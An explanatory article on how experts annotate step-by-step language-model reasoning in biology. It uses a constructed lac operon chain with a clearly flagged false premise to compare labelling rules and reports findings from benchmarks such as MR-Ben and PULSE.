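# Expert step-by-step checking of language-model reasoning in biology, and how an early factual error leads to a wrong conclusion

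## Reasoning chains in biology and the false early premise

A reasoning chain, or reasoning trace, is the sequence of written steps that a language model produces before or with its answer to a question. If asked whether a drug will raise or lower the level of a protein, a model will typically write that the drug blocks a receptor, that the receptor then stops sending its signal, that a gene is therefore not expressed, and so on until it reaches an answer. In expert step-by-step checking, a person trained in the field reads the chain and marks each step, not just the final answer. Much of the purpose of this checking is to catch a false statement of fact near the start, from which the model then reasons correctly to a wrong conclusion.

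*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of methods for grading model reasoning, distinguishes the query (the whole input, including any documents supplied with the question), the trace and the answer. A trace is running text, so graders must first divide it into steps. The simplest rules split it at each sentence or blank line. These rules can produce steps of uneven size because models learn different layouts from their training data, so some researchers use a language model to divide the trace instead. A step is whatever unit the annotators chose, usually a sentence or a numbered paragraph. It can contain more than one atomic claim, which is the smallest statement that someone can check on its own as true or false. For example, "The drug enters the liver and blocks the enzyme there" is one step with two atomic claims.

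### Mechanistic reasoning

Biologists often explain by mechanism, linking a cause to an effect through the molecules, cells or organs between them. In *Causal Mechanistic Reasoning as a Tool to Explore Medical Students’ Predictions*, Bloch, Noyes and colleagues (2025) start from the philosophers Phyllis Illari and Jon Williamson's definition of a mechanism as entities (the parts of a system) and activities (what those parts do) whose organisation is responsible for the phenomenon. To reason mechanistically, a person goes down at least one level of scale to find the relevant parts, works out their properties and behaviour, and connects that behaviour back to the phenomenon. Bloch and colleagues asked medical students which adverse effect to expect from SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drugs. The full explanation is that the drug blocks a transporter in the kidney, the kidney takes back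 less glucose, glucose passes into the urine, microbes feed on it, and urogenital infections follow.

*BioMaze* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of about 5,100 questions from research papers on biological pathways, includes a molecular example. Blocking the muscarinic M3 receptors of taste cells reduces calcium release in some of those cells. This lowers their output of the signalling molecule ATP, which in turn weakens the response of the sensory nerve fibres. Each link has a direction, up or down, so reversing one link reverses every effect after it, including the final answer.

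### A constructed example: lactose and β-galactosidase

The following chain is a constructed example, not the output of a model. The question is how adding lactose affects the amount of β-galactosidase, the enzyme that splits lactose, in the bacterium *Escherichia coli* when no glucose is present. The gene for this enzyme belongs to the *lac* operon, a group of neighbouring genes that the cell switches on and off together. A protein called the lac repressor can switch them off by binding to a short stretch of DNA (the operator) and preventing transcription, the copying of the genes into RNA.

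| Step | Text of the chain | True of the cell? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some of the lactose becomes allolactose. | Yes | Fact from outside the chain |
| 2 | Allolactose tightens the lac repressor's grip on the DNA. | No, it loosens the grip | Supposed fact from outside the chain |
| 3 | So the repressor stays on the operator. | No | Follows from steps 1 and 2 |
| 4 | A repressor on the operator blocks transcription. | Yes | Fact from outside the chain |
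| 5 | So the amount of β-galactosidase falls. | No, it rises | Follows from steps 2, 3 and 4 |

In a living cell, allolactose binds to the core of the lac repressor and changes its shape, so that it releases the operator (Gatti-Lafranconi, Dijkman and colleagues, 2013, *A single mutation in the core domain of the lac repressor*). With no repressor bound, the cell expresses the *lac* genes several hundred times more strongly, according to *The impact of metabolism on the adaptation of organisms to environmental change*. The right answer is therefore that the enzyme's level rises steeply.

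Everything after step 2 still follows. Suppose that allolactose did make the repressor bind the operator more tightly. Step 1 supplies the allolactose, so the repressor would stay on the operator, which is step 3. Step 4 is true in any case. Step 5 depends on a fact that the chain omits. The repressor was already on the operator before the lactose arrived, so merely staying there would leave the enzyme level unchanged. But repression is leaky: even without lactose, the cell makes a little β-galactosidase, which it needs to produce the first allolactose. Tighter binding would reduce this leakage, so the enzyme level would fall. Gatti-Lafranconi and colleagues observed such a reduction when they changed a single amino acid of the repressor. The mutant appeared to bind the operator more tightly, and leakage, which they measured with a fluorescent protein in place of the *lac* enzymes, dropped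 tenfold.

### Premises and kinds of error

Step 2 is the first error step, the earliest step that an annotator marks as wrong. Steps 3 and 5 are dependent steps, which follow validly from their premises but have at least one false premise. Annotation schemes differ in how they mark such steps. A repeated error is a later step that restates an earlier false claim. This chain has none, but a sixth step that read "By strengthening the repressor's hold, allolactose saves the cell energy" would be one. Propagation is the spread of the error from step 2 through step 3 to the conclusion.

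These terms rest on the notion of a premise, an earlier claim on which a later step relies. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), which concerns the diagnosis of faulty chains, the model GPT-5 looks for premises by a plain test: an earlier step counts if the next step directly relies on information from it, and the question itself can count as step 0. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, give a formal version. Let sᵢ be a step and Pᵢ a set of steps that come before it. Write F(sᵢ | Pᵢ) = 1 if a checker can verify sᵢ from Pᵢ alone, and 0 otherwise. Pᵢ is the set of premises of sᵢ when two conditions hold:

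- F(sᵢ | Pᵢ) = 1, so the set is enough;
- F(sᵢ | Pᵢ without sⱼ) = 0 for every sⱼ in Pᵢ, so nothing in the set is spare.

Mukherjee and colleagues then distinguish native errors, which are steps that are wrong in themselves, from accumulation errors, which are steps that are valid in isolation but have at least one incorrect premise. "Accumulation error" means the same thing as "dependent step".

The formal definition suits their material, which ranges from grade-school word problems to competition mathematics, better than it suits the lactose chain. Most lines in a worked math solution follow from earlier lines. But steps 1, 2 and 4 of the lactose chain each introduce a new fact, and a checker has to go outside the chain to judge it. For example, no earlier step establishes whether allolactose strengthens or weakens the repressor's binding to DNA.

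Finding the first wrong step in a chain is harder than judging steps one by one, even when the chain involves no outside facts. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), a study of models that learn to score each step of a chain, includes a test on 100 synthetic symbolic chains of seven to ten steps, with labels from the synthesis rather than from human experts. GPT-5 scored 0.866 at classifying steps as valid or invalid, but 0.575 at naming the first invalid one. The older GPT-4o scored 0.479 and 0.160. Some of the gap between the two tasks comes from compounding, since a marker who judges each step correctly 87 per cent of the time gets four in a row right about 57 per cent of the time.

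### Valid inferences and true conclusions

An inference is valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are true. Lee and Hockenmaier grade the validity of a step separately from its groundedness. A step is grounded if it is factually true according to the query and any evidence that comes with it. It is valid if the earlier steps entail it or, under a looser definition, if it does not contradict them. Their example is the false statement that Albert Einstein died in 1965, which is ungrounded if the query gives the year as 1955, and invalid if earlier steps give his birth year as 1879 and his age at death as 76. When a biology question comes with no document, the checker has to judge groundedness from the literature or their own knowledge. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) similarly gives each step one score for factual correctness against outside sources and another for how much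 it reduces uncertainty about the final answer.

A false premise does not always lead to a false conclusion. If step 4 of the lactose chain were changed to the false claim that a repressor on the operator switches transcription on, step 5 would become "So the amount of β-galactosidase rises." This answer is correct, although it rests on two false statements. When a question asks only for a direction and the causes form a single line, any even number of reversed links gives the correct direction.

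### Outcome grading

Outcome grading scores only the final answer, by comparing it with the answer key (the answer a dataset records as correct). It would give no marks to the lactose chain with one false fact, but full marks to the version with two.

Correct answers reached through faulty steps are common in hard mathematics. Lee and Hockenmaier cite ProcessBench, a 2024 dataset in which human experts located the errors in solutions by language models of that period. Invalid chains with correct answers reached 51.8 per cent on one set of olympiad-level problems. People can also answer correctly without giving the full reasoning. In the study by Bloch and colleagues, 67 per cent of 88 students picked the right adverse effect from five options, but only 25 per cent gave the full mechanism, according to the researchers' coding of the written explanations. Students who reasoned mechanistically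 were still far more likely to choose correctly (Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.80).

Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, argue that accuracy on final answers does little to help diagnose the process behind an individual solution. For the lactose chain, a score of zero would hide that the model has most of the operon right and needs correction on only one point, about allolactose.

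*DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, makes the case for biology in particular. One example question is whether knocking down the gene ABCF1 in HepG2 cells, a line of human liver cancer cells, affects the expression of another gene, ARCN1. A model can invent a plausible pathway between the two genes and still guess the right answer. Chan and colleagues consider such a model arguably more dangerous than one that is plainly wrong, because it can mislead researchers into wasted experiments. They do not measure that harm, but guessing right is easy when the only possible answers are yes and no.

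### Why biology is harder to check than arithmetic

If a chain contains the line 17 × 6 = 112, a reader can find the error from that line alone by redoing the multiplication and getting 102. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore look for mathematical errors by showing a model the single step without the rest of the chain. But a checker cannot calculate what allolactose does to a repressor. Biologists found that out by experiment, so the checker has to know the result or look it up.

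A checker who looks up the false step in haste, or argues by analogy from another repressor, can find apparent support for it because it closely resembles several true statements. Tryptophan binds to and activates the repressor that controls tryptophan genes, much as step 2 describes, as Pan, Röschinger and colleagues (2024) note in *Deciphering regulatory architectures of bacterial promoters from synthetic expression patterns*. Lactose itself, unlike allolactose, makes the lac repressor bind the operator more strongly. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2017) had to account for this effect when they re-engineered the protein in *Design and application of a lactulose biosensor*.

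Biological facts also hold only under certain conditions. When Gatti-Lafranconi and colleagues varied the amino acid at one position of the lac repressor, about 35 per cent of the resulting library still bound the operator but could no longer respond to an inducer. In a cell with such a repressor, adding lactose would not raise the enzyme. Glucose would also change the answer, because it keeps the operon's expression low, so the question had to exclude it. More conditions apply in animals and humans. Chan and colleagues list cell type, tissue and disease state, and the BioMaze questions specify settings such as mouse skeletal muscle. Zhao and colleagues found that a prior intervention on the system made their questions harder. GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, answered 67 per cent of open-ended questions correctly under natural conditions and 43 per cent after an intervention,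 with another language model as grader. With two worked examples in the prompt, the scores were 63 and 56 per cent. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) describes biological knowledge as vast, fragmented and often incomplete, so a checker may find no settled fact for some questions.

Nothing in the later steps alerts a reader to the error either. Steps 3 to 5 of the lactose chain read like a textbook account of repression, and step 4 could appear in one unchanged. *THOR* (2026), a paper on questions that take several linked look-ups, calls the result a "locally coherent but globally wrong chain". In its example, the first step confuses the author of *The Hobbit* with a name connected to the film, and the later steps build on the wrong name without further error.

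Zhao and colleagues found a related failure in biology when they classified 200 wrong answers by models from the GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 period, with the help of a biology PhD student. In ordinary reasoning chains, the main error was misjudging an event within a correctly identified pathway. A checker must know the event, not just the pathway, to catch this error. The cost of such experts' time is one reason expert labels for biology chains are scarce.

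## How experts mark a chain step by step

An annotation protocol is the set of instructions annotators follow when they mark a chain. It covers the size of a step, the available labels, the sources annotators may consult, and what they do after finding an error. The protocol can change the result even when annotators agree about the biology. For example, if two annotators know the same facts about the *lac* operon but follow different instructions, one may mark a single step of the lactose chain as wrong and the other may mark three.

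Many protocols build on *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), in which human labellers marked each step of solutions to competition mathematics problems by a version of GPT-4. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 step labels. *MR-Ben* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to seven subjects, and 1,035 of its 5,975 solutions are in biology. The solutions came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2 and Mistral-Medium, all now several generations old. For *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026), GPT labelled about 10,000 steps on medical and biological questions, and graduate students checked part of the work. The team, which is not the one behind BioMaze, used the labels to train and test PULSE, a detector of factual errors.

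### Cutting the chain into steps

All three teams made the model write in steps, which avoided the problem of dividing free text. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to put each step on a new line. Zeng and colleagues asked for numbered steps that go through the answer options one at a time. The PULSE researchers prompted the model to begin each step with the word "Step". They then used a simple pattern match to split the text at those words and discarded any step that did not fit the format. They note that free-form text would need a more flexible method, such as splitting it by meaning.

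A numbered step can be long enough to hold several atomic claims. Biology solutions in MR-Ben average 188 words over 5.1 steps, or about 37 words per step. A bare label on such a step does not show which claim is false, so MR-Ben annotators also write down the reason for the error. The students who checked the PULSE labels first broke each step into its atomic claims. They counted the whole step as an error if any claim was false or unsupported.

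A step boundary can also separate a claim from the model's endorsement of it. The MR-Ben guidelines for biology include a sample question on C4 and CAM plants, which reduce photorespiration (a reaction that wastes fixed carbon) in different ways. In step 1, GPT-3.5 repeats option A, the false claim that CAM plants fix carbon dioxide as ribulose 1,5-bisphosphate. In step 2, it calls this option accurate. Under the guidelines, merely repeating a wrong option is not an error, so the sample annotation marks step 2 instead of step 1. The stated reason is that CAM plants fix carbon dioxide with the same enzyme as C4 plants, although the annotation mistakenly names the product as oxalic acid instead of oxaloacetate.

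### What the annotators can see and look up

PRM800K labellers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution. Lightman and colleagues withheld the solution to avoid biasing labellers towards one route, but provided the answer because they thought it could help labellers resolve their own misunderstandings. The annotators for *AutoPRM* (2024), who marked solutions to arithmetic and commonsense questions, had both the answer and the standard solution. MR-Ben annotators saw the answer key.

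GPT also had the correct answer when it labelled steps for PULSE, but it was told not to mark a step wrong merely for disagreeing with that answer. Chan and colleagues made more use of the correct answer. For questions on gene regulation, they gave it to a model judge and asked whether each step moved the reasoning towards it or away from it.

The answer key is most useful when an error has changed the answer. If a chain concludes that lactose lowers the level of β-galactosidase, an annotator who knows that lactose raises it can tell that some link is wrong and look for it. The version of the lactose chain with two false facts ends in the right answer, so comparing that answer with the key doesn't reveal the errors. Under the MR-Ben guidelines, annotators are therefore supposed to read every solution carefully, even when its answer matches the key.

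Annotators in biology also need sources. Under the MR-Ben guidelines, they consult textbooks, search engines and authoritative references but may not use language models. This ban matters because the benchmark tests whether language models can find the same errors. If a model had helped with the labels, it could be graded against its own misconceptions.

"Expert" covers a wide range of qualifications. MR-Ben annotators came through an annotation company, held at least a bachelor's degree, and had to do well on a small trial set in their subject. The guidelines require professional expertise for medicine but not for biology. The biology questions are at the level of American high schools and universities, so a graduate with a textbook can answer many of them. A question about how one gene affects another in a particular cell line would need someone closer to the research.

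Some protocols penalise claims that take too long to check. *VersaPRM* (2025), a study of step scoring in several subjects, defines a good step as one that a checker can verify from common knowledge, a simple calculation or a quick reference. A step that requires an obscure reference counts as bad, even if it is true. This rule is reasonable for schoolwork, but many true statements in biology rest on a single paper. One example is the finding that a mutant lac repressor reduced leakage tenfold.

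### The labels

PRM800K labels each step positive, neutral or negative. A positive step is correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify, and it makes progress towards the solution. A neutral step meets the first three conditions but makes no progress. All other steps are negative. Lightman and colleagues also describe neutral as a label for ambiguous cases, such as a step that is technically valid but a poor suggestion. This let them decide later whether to count those steps as good or bad.

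The neutral label has a different meaning in MR-Ben, where it covers background statements, descriptions of facts or formulas, and exploratory steps without obvious errors. For example, step 4 of the lactose chain correctly states that a repressor on the operator blocks transcription. An annotator could label it positive under the PRM800K instructions and neutral under MR-Ben's, so counts of neutral steps from the two datasets are not comparable.

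The positive label also combines two properties that Lee and Hockenmaier treat separately: validity and utility, which is a step's contribution to reaching the correct answer. Step 4, for example, is true but helps produce the wrong conclusion in this chain. Chan and colleagues warn in their prompt that a scientifically correct step may still lie off the best path, yet their "correct" label requires both accuracy and a meaningful contribution. A label for truth alone is more useful for finding where a false fact entered a chain.

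### The first-error rule

Under the first-error rule, annotators read from the top, mark each step, and stop at the first one that is wrong. Lightman and colleagues adopted this rule in the second of two labelling phases. In the first phase, which produced about 5 per cent of the labels, labellers rated candidates for each next step and could write their own if every candidate was negative. Otherwise the solution continued from a random positive candidate, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Many solutions grew long without making progress. In the second phase, the model wrote whole solutions in advance and the task ended at the first negative step. To take part, labellers had to reach at least 75 per cent agreement with the researchers' own labels on a 30-question test.

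In one record from PRM800K, the task is to find the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20). The solution has 16 steps. The labeller rated the first two as neutral and the third as negative, because it factorises 200,000 as 2⁹ × 5⁴ instead of 2⁶ × 5⁵. The labelling ended there, so steps 4 to 16 have no labels. Steps 4 to 14, which factorise 20! and recall how to find a common factor, are all true. Steps 15 and 16 use the false factorisation and arrive at 320,000 instead of 40,000.

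Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first mistake because they wanted to compare step labels with outcome grading. Both methods give the same information about a correct solution, and for an incorrect one, the step labels add only the location of the first mistake. Labels on later steps would have given step marking a further advantage. Stopping also limits the labelling work, because a labeller without an easily checked answer has to find the first mistake anyway to know that a solution is wrong.

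*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), a paper on training models to score steps, offers a more principled defence. Later steps inherit an earlier error, and their individual correctness becomes "ill-defined". The paper therefore labels prefixes, each consisting of the question and the first *t* steps. Let yₜ = 1 if the prefix contains an error and 0 otherwise. Then yₜ ≤ yₜ₊₁, since adding a step cannot remove an earlier error. The lactose chain gets the labels 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. The fourth label means only that at least one of steps 1 to 4 contains an error. The AutoPRM procedure is cruder, since it labels every step after the first significant error "incorrect". It would label step 4 incorrect, although that step is true.

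MR-Ben uses the first-error rule in three stages:

- Answer correctness. A solution whose answer differs from the key is automatically incorrect. If the answer matches, annotators read the whole solution to decide whether the reasoning supports it.
- First error step. For each incorrect solution, annotators find the earliest wrong step.
- Reason and correction. They explain the error and rewrite that step, but do not repair the steps after it.

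For the lactose chain, an annotator would mark the solution incorrect and identify step 2 as the first error. The annotator would then explain that allolactose makes the repressor bind DNA less tightly, and rewrite step 2 to say so. Step 3 would no longer follow, but the annotator would leave it unchanged.

### The independent rule

Under the PULSE protocol, experts judge every step separately. A step is a factual error if it asserts at least one atomic claim that is false or that established knowledge does not support. Experts count a repeated error each time it appears. A step is not an error just because an earlier one was wrong, so experts leave it unmarked if it draws a valid conditional inference from a false premise and asserts nothing false itself.

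Whether an annotator marks a step can depend on a single word. Step 3 of the lactose chain reads "So the repressor stays on the operator". An annotator marks it because it is a false statement about the cell, but would leave "If allolactose tightens the grip, the repressor stays on the operator" unmarked because that conditional is true. Language models usually write the first kind of sentence and leave the "if" unstated. An annotator who read "so" as shorthand for a conditional could reasonably pass step 3. GPT's prompt doesn't include this distinction, only the question of whether the step contains a knowledge error when judged independently.

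Zhao and colleagues used a different rule in the same study to build a collection of reference facts. They told GPT-5.1 to go through chains and accept any step that follows correctly from the previous result, even if that result was wrong, unless the step adds new false knowledge. Under this rule, only step 2 of the lactose chain would count as incorrect.

*BioPRM* (2026), which applies step labels to written laboratory protocols, also marks errors where they occur. It does not automatically mark the unchanged steps after an early mistake as wrong. This suits laboratory protocols, where an instruction in step 6 to spin the tube for five minutes may still be right even if step 2 gives the wrong buffer. Each wrong step gets one main error type, depending on whether the fault lies in the action, the object, a parameter such as temperature, or the state of the material.

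### The premise-linked rule

Mukherjee and colleagues record each step's premises, the earlier steps it relies on, in a directed acyclic graph. Each step is a point, an arrow runs to it from each of its premises, and no path along the arrows leads back to its start. In the lactose chain, arrows run from steps 1 and 2 to step 3, and from steps 2, 3 and 4 to step 5. Steps 1, 2 and 4 have no incoming arrows.

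The marking then takes three passes:

1. Find the premises of each step.
2. Check each step for errors of its own. A checker looks for mathematical mistakes in the step alone, and for logical inconsistency in the step together with its premises.
3. Follow the arrows. A step that passed the second check but has an incorrect premise becomes an accumulation error, or dependent step.

If dependent steps also count as incorrect premises, the label passes along the arrows as far as the error reaches.

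For the second pass to work in biology, the annotator has to ask whether a step introduces a false fact from outside the chain or only draws on what the chain already contains. In mathematics, a checker who sees only the line "12 × 5 = 60" will accept it, even if the 12 came from an earlier mistake. But a biologist who sees only "So the repressor stays on the operator", with a note that lactose is present, will call it false. Step 3 would then count as a new error instead of a dependent one.

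The chains in this work are solutions to mathematics problems by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. No biologist took part, and OpenAI's o1-preview did most of the labelling, identifying both the premises and the errors. Two of the researchers inspected 71 samples and disagreed with 4 of the premise annotations and 5 of the error annotations.

Mukherjee and colleagues also compared asking a model to name all the premises of a step at once with asking it to judge every pair of steps separately. The pairwise method takes more work, since a chain of *n* steps has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 120 for the 16-step solution above. It was also less accurate. On grade-school problems with wrong answers, the share of GPT-4o's proposed links that were right fell from 85 to 68 per cent, because the model often linked steps that were only indirectly related. Extra links do little harm, unlike missing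 ones, which can hide the source of an error.

### The lactose chain under each rule

| Step | First-error rule | Independent rule | Premise-linked rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Some lactose becomes allolactose. | Correct | No error | Correct |
| 2. Allolactose tightens the repressor's grip. | Wrong; marking stops | Error | New error (source) |
| 3. So the repressor stays on the operator. | No label | Error | Dependent on 2 |
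| 4. A repressor on the operator blocks transcription. | No label | No error | Correct |
| 5. So the amount of β-galactosidase falls. | No label | Error | Dependent on 2 and 3 |

The first-error rule gives a useful result with the least work, but it does not record how the error spreads. Another biology example from MR-Ben has the same label as the lactose chain, "first error: step 2", although its error has no effect on the final answer. The question is which statement most weakens the claim that the human appendix is vestigial, a leftover organ without a function. In step 2, Claude 2 claims that a larger appendix in fossil hominids would weaken it. The annotators disagreed, since an organ that has shrunk may well have lost its function. Claude 2 still chose the right option, the presence of defensive lymphatic tissue, because of what it wrote in step 3, which does not rely on step 2.

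The rule also hides later errors that arise independently of the first. In the C4 and CAM example, GPT-3.5 rejects option B, the correct answer, in step 4. This mistake about CAM plants does not follow from the one in step 2, so correcting step 2 alone would have left the model rejecting all four options. A reader who saw only the first-error label would probably blame the wrong answer entirely on step 2.

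With the independent rule, the true step 4 of the lactose chain keeps its good label, and a second error gets its own mark. But the marks don't show how the errors are connected, so three errors in the lactose chain look like three gaps in the model's knowledge, when there is only one. A model that repeats its false claim in every step will also seem to have more gaps than one that makes the claim once. The rule also does not test inferences. In the version with two false facts, an annotator marks steps 2, 3 and 4 but not the conclusion, because it is true, though only by luck.

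The premise-linked rule handles that version best, with steps 2 and 4 as new errors and steps 3 and 5 as dependent. But "dependent" describes how a step was reached, not whether it is true, so it covers a false conclusion in one version and a true one in the other. Arrows can also start only from written steps, and step 5 relies on the leaky expression of the operon, which the chain never mentions. Lee and Hockenmaier would call this a problem of coherence, because the earlier steps do not supply what a later one needs. They regard coherence as more subjective than validity, because people differ on which obvious facts a writer may leave out. Biologists leave out many such facts, so two annotators could draw different graphs of the same chain.

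### A trace about blood flow in the leg

Zhao and colleagues print a complete annotated chain. The question is how venous blood flow in the lower limb appears on duplex Doppler, an ultrasound method that shows both the vessel and the blood moving through it. The options are monophasic, biphasic, triphasic and non-phasic, and the answer key lists monophasic as correct. GPT generated the study's labels, and two graduate students checked them against medical and biological references. The study used two small open models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

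The first four steps are labeled error-free. They restate the question, describe the ultrasound method, mention that veins have valves to prevent backflow, and list influences on the flow such as gravity and muscle contraction. Step 5 gives the most common flow pattern in these veins as triphasic, with systolic, diastolic and post-contraction phases. GPT's explanation for the error label is that venous flow is monophasic, with changes due to breathing and muscular compression, and that triphasic flow is typical of peripheral arteries.

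In step 6, the model attributes the triphasic pattern to the valves opening and closing in sequence. This is again labeled a factual error, because no such mechanism produces triphasic flow in veins. In step 7, the model looks for the option that matches "the triphasic pattern observed in the lower limb veins" and answers triphasic, which is also an error. Zhao and colleagues stress that steps 6 and 7 are labeled for their own claims, not because step 5 was wrong.

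The other two rules would give different records. An annotator using the first-error rule would mark step 5 and stop, and so would never record the invented mechanism, which is informative because it shows the model producing an explanation for something that does not happen. Under the premise-linked rule, step 5 is the source, and step 7 is a dependent step that also repeats the error. Step 6 is harder to classify because it relies on step 5 for the pattern and on the true step 3 for the valves, but also adds a false claim of its own. The procedure of Mukherjee and colleagues would label it only as a new error, because their third pass applies only to steps that passed the second. An annotator would need two labels to record both facts.

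The two students divided the questions between them, so normally only one person reviewed a given chain. They reviewed every chain with a wrong final answer, including this one, and corrected the labelling errors they found. For chains with a correct answer, they reviewed only a random sample of 100 questions, or about 400 steps, and found more than 95 per cent of the labels accurate. Most labels on correct-answer chains therefore come from GPT alone, and in these chains an annotator gets no hint from the final answer that a step is wrong.

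### Unreachable results and self-correction

Zeng and colleagues define a wrong step in two inconsistent ways. In the body of their paper, the correct result can still be reached after a positive or neutral step, but not after the first negative step. Taken literally, this means that a chain with the right answer cannot contain a negative step, yet the annotators marked negative steps in such chains, as in the appendix example. Under the annotators' guidelines, an obvious error counts as wrong "regardless of whether this error affects the final calculation result". Since the annotators followed these guidelines, the second definition probably describes the labels better.

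"Unreachable" causes a further difficulty, because a model can correct an earlier step. Suppose the lactose chain had a sixth step: "But allolactose is known to induce the operon, so it must loosen the grip, and the enzyme rises." The correct result would then be reachable from step 2, even though step 2 is still false. Under the AutoPRM instructions, a step is a significant error if it is incorrect, or if the model can no longer reach the correct solution "without revising that step". With that added condition, step 2 would count as an error whether or not the model later corrected it.

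The same ambiguity affects labels made without human annotators. Some researchers score a step by having a model continue from it many times and counting how often the continuations reach the right answer. According to *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), a false step can get a good score if the continuations repair it. The paper's remedy is to have a language model look for later steps that explicitly revise the earlier one. A continuation that succeeds only through such a revision counts as a failure.

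*Beyond the First Error* (2025), on mathematical reasoning, sets out two rules for marking the steps after a mistake. A step that builds on the mistake is incorrect (error propagation). A step that corrects the mistake, or starts a new approach without errors, is correct (error cessation). In the extended lactose chain, steps 3 and 5 would be incorrect and step 6 correct. Neither rule clearly covers step 4, which is true but doesn't build on the mistake or correct it. Such steps are common in biology, where chains keep introducing new facts.

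*First Try Matters* (2025) examined what reasoning models write after reaching a first candidate answer, and found that these reflections mostly confirmed the answer and seldom corrected it. The analysis does not cover corrections that a model makes before its first answer, and an annotator who stops at the first error will also miss these.

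## What annotated biology chains show

MR-Ben and PULSE both include step-by-step error counts for biology reasoning chains, but only for exam questions and for models that are now several generations old. For research questions and newer models, the evidence is less direct. Researchers have sorted whole wrong answers by type, compared single links from a model with a curated network, or written marking schemes for finished responses.

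### Where the first error falls

The MR-Ben annotators, who needed only a bachelor's degree to qualify, judged 59.6 per cent of the 1,035 biology solutions correct. In the other 418, the first error came at step 2.7 on average. Zeng and colleagues found that the first error came at a similar step in other subjects, although the share of correct solutions varied widely.

| Subject | Solutions judged correct | Average number of steps | Average first error step |
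|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 59.6% | 5.1 | 2.7 |
| Logic | 51.1% | 5.3 | 2.8 |
| Physics | 47.8% | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| Chemistry | 45.0% | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| Medicine | 31.0% | 5.3 | 3.0 |
| Mathematics | 16.2% | 6.8 | 3.1 |

These figures do not show that biology errors cluster early. If first errors were spread evenly over five steps, their average position would be step 3, only slightly later than the observed 2.7. Even if errors were equally likely at every step, the average would fall below 3, because a chain can contain several errors and the annotators recorded only the earliest. If each of five steps has the same independent chance *p* of being wrong, the share of chains with at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵. To match the 40.4 per cent of biology solutions that were incorrect, *p* has to be just under 10 per cent. Among the chains with an error, the first one would then come at step 2.8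 on average, almost exactly the observed 2.7. Zeng and colleagues also describe first errors as fairly evenly spread in most subjects.

The layout of the chains makes the step number even less informative. The models went through the four answer options one at a time, so the first four steps are often independent of each other, and only the last step relies on the others. A first error at step 2 therefore usually means that the model misjudged option B, not that it went wrong near the start of a causal explanation like the lactose chain.

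In one example, GPT-3.5 had to pick which of four statements natural selection is not based on. It correctly accepted the first three: that populations vary genetically, that the best-adapted individuals tend to leave the most offspring, and that longer survivors tend to leave more offspring. In step 4, the last written step, it also accepted the statement that individuals adapt to their environments and thereby evolve. The annotators marked this step as the first error, because populations evolve and individuals do not. This error left the model no exception to choose, and it wrongly answered "genetic variation", which it had called fundamental in step 1. The first-error label does not record that contradiction.

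Longer biology solutions were also no more likely to be wrong. The correlation between length and correctness was 0.009, compared with −0.127 in chemistry and −0.115 in mathematics. One possible reason is that a longer discussion of option A adds no premises to the discussion of option B, whereas each link added to a causal chain is another place where the explanation can fail.

### How many steps contain a false claim

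The PULSE data include 717 biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice benchmark from which MR-Ben took its biology questions. GPT labelled 4,257 steps, and two graduate students corrected the labels. The final labels marked 943 steps (22.1 per cent) as factual errors, or about 1.3 per chain. The biology count appears to come from only one of the study's two small models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, because a slightly smaller set of that model's steps had a similar error share, 22.4 per cent. On 300 medical questions, the share was 36.4 per cent. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of medical questions, which the model often answered wrongly.

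The 22.1 per cent rate is more than twice the roughly 10 per cent that would fit the MR-Ben figures. The models, questions and labelling rules all differ. The PULSE count includes repeated errors, while the MR-Ben annotators stopped at the first error. The PULSE counts also do not record where the false steps occurred, so they cannot show whether those steps came early.

The students reviewed all the wrong-answer chains but only a sample of the right-answer ones, which can bias the comparison. If GPT misses a false claim, a student will probably notice and label it in a wrong-answer chain, but it will probably stay uncounted in a right-answer chain. False steps would then seem more concentrated in wrong-answer chains than they are. GPT can also flag a true step as false. These errors would remain mainly in right-answer chains and make the two groups look more alike than they are.

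Labelling errors in right-answer chains could have only a modest effect on the overall share of false steps. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered the same biology questions in another part of the study, it got 72.5 per cent right, or about 520 questions. If the labelled chains were right about as often, about 3,100 of the 4,257 steps were in right-answer chains. At a labelling error rate of 5 per cent, roughly the upper limit in the students' sample, about 155 of those steps would be mislabelled, which could move the overall share by at most 3.6 percentage points in either direction. But if most of the 155 were false steps labelled as correct, they could be a large part of the false steps in right-answer chains, which matter most for judging how often a model is right for the wrong reasons.

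The sample may also provide little evidence about biology, because most of it was probably medical. It averaged about four steps per question, close to the 3.7 in the medical training questions and well below the 5.9 in biology.

To test their error detector, Zhao and colleagues took 4,097 of the biology steps and removed the 435 that contained a hedge, a word such as "may", "possibly" or "suggests". The share of false steps fell only from 22.4 to 21.2 per cent. These figures imply that about a third of the hedged steps were false, and that about 85 per cent of all false steps contained no hedge. A checker who concentrated on the hedged steps would therefore miss most of the errors.

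### Faulty steps and missing steps in pathway questions

Most BioMaze questions ask what happens to one part of a biological system when another part changes, so they resemble the lactose example more than exam questions do. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1-405B drafted the questions from more than 6,000 research papers, so the answer key is based on experimental results rather than textbook predictions. Human experts rejected about 60 per cent of the drafts they reviewed.

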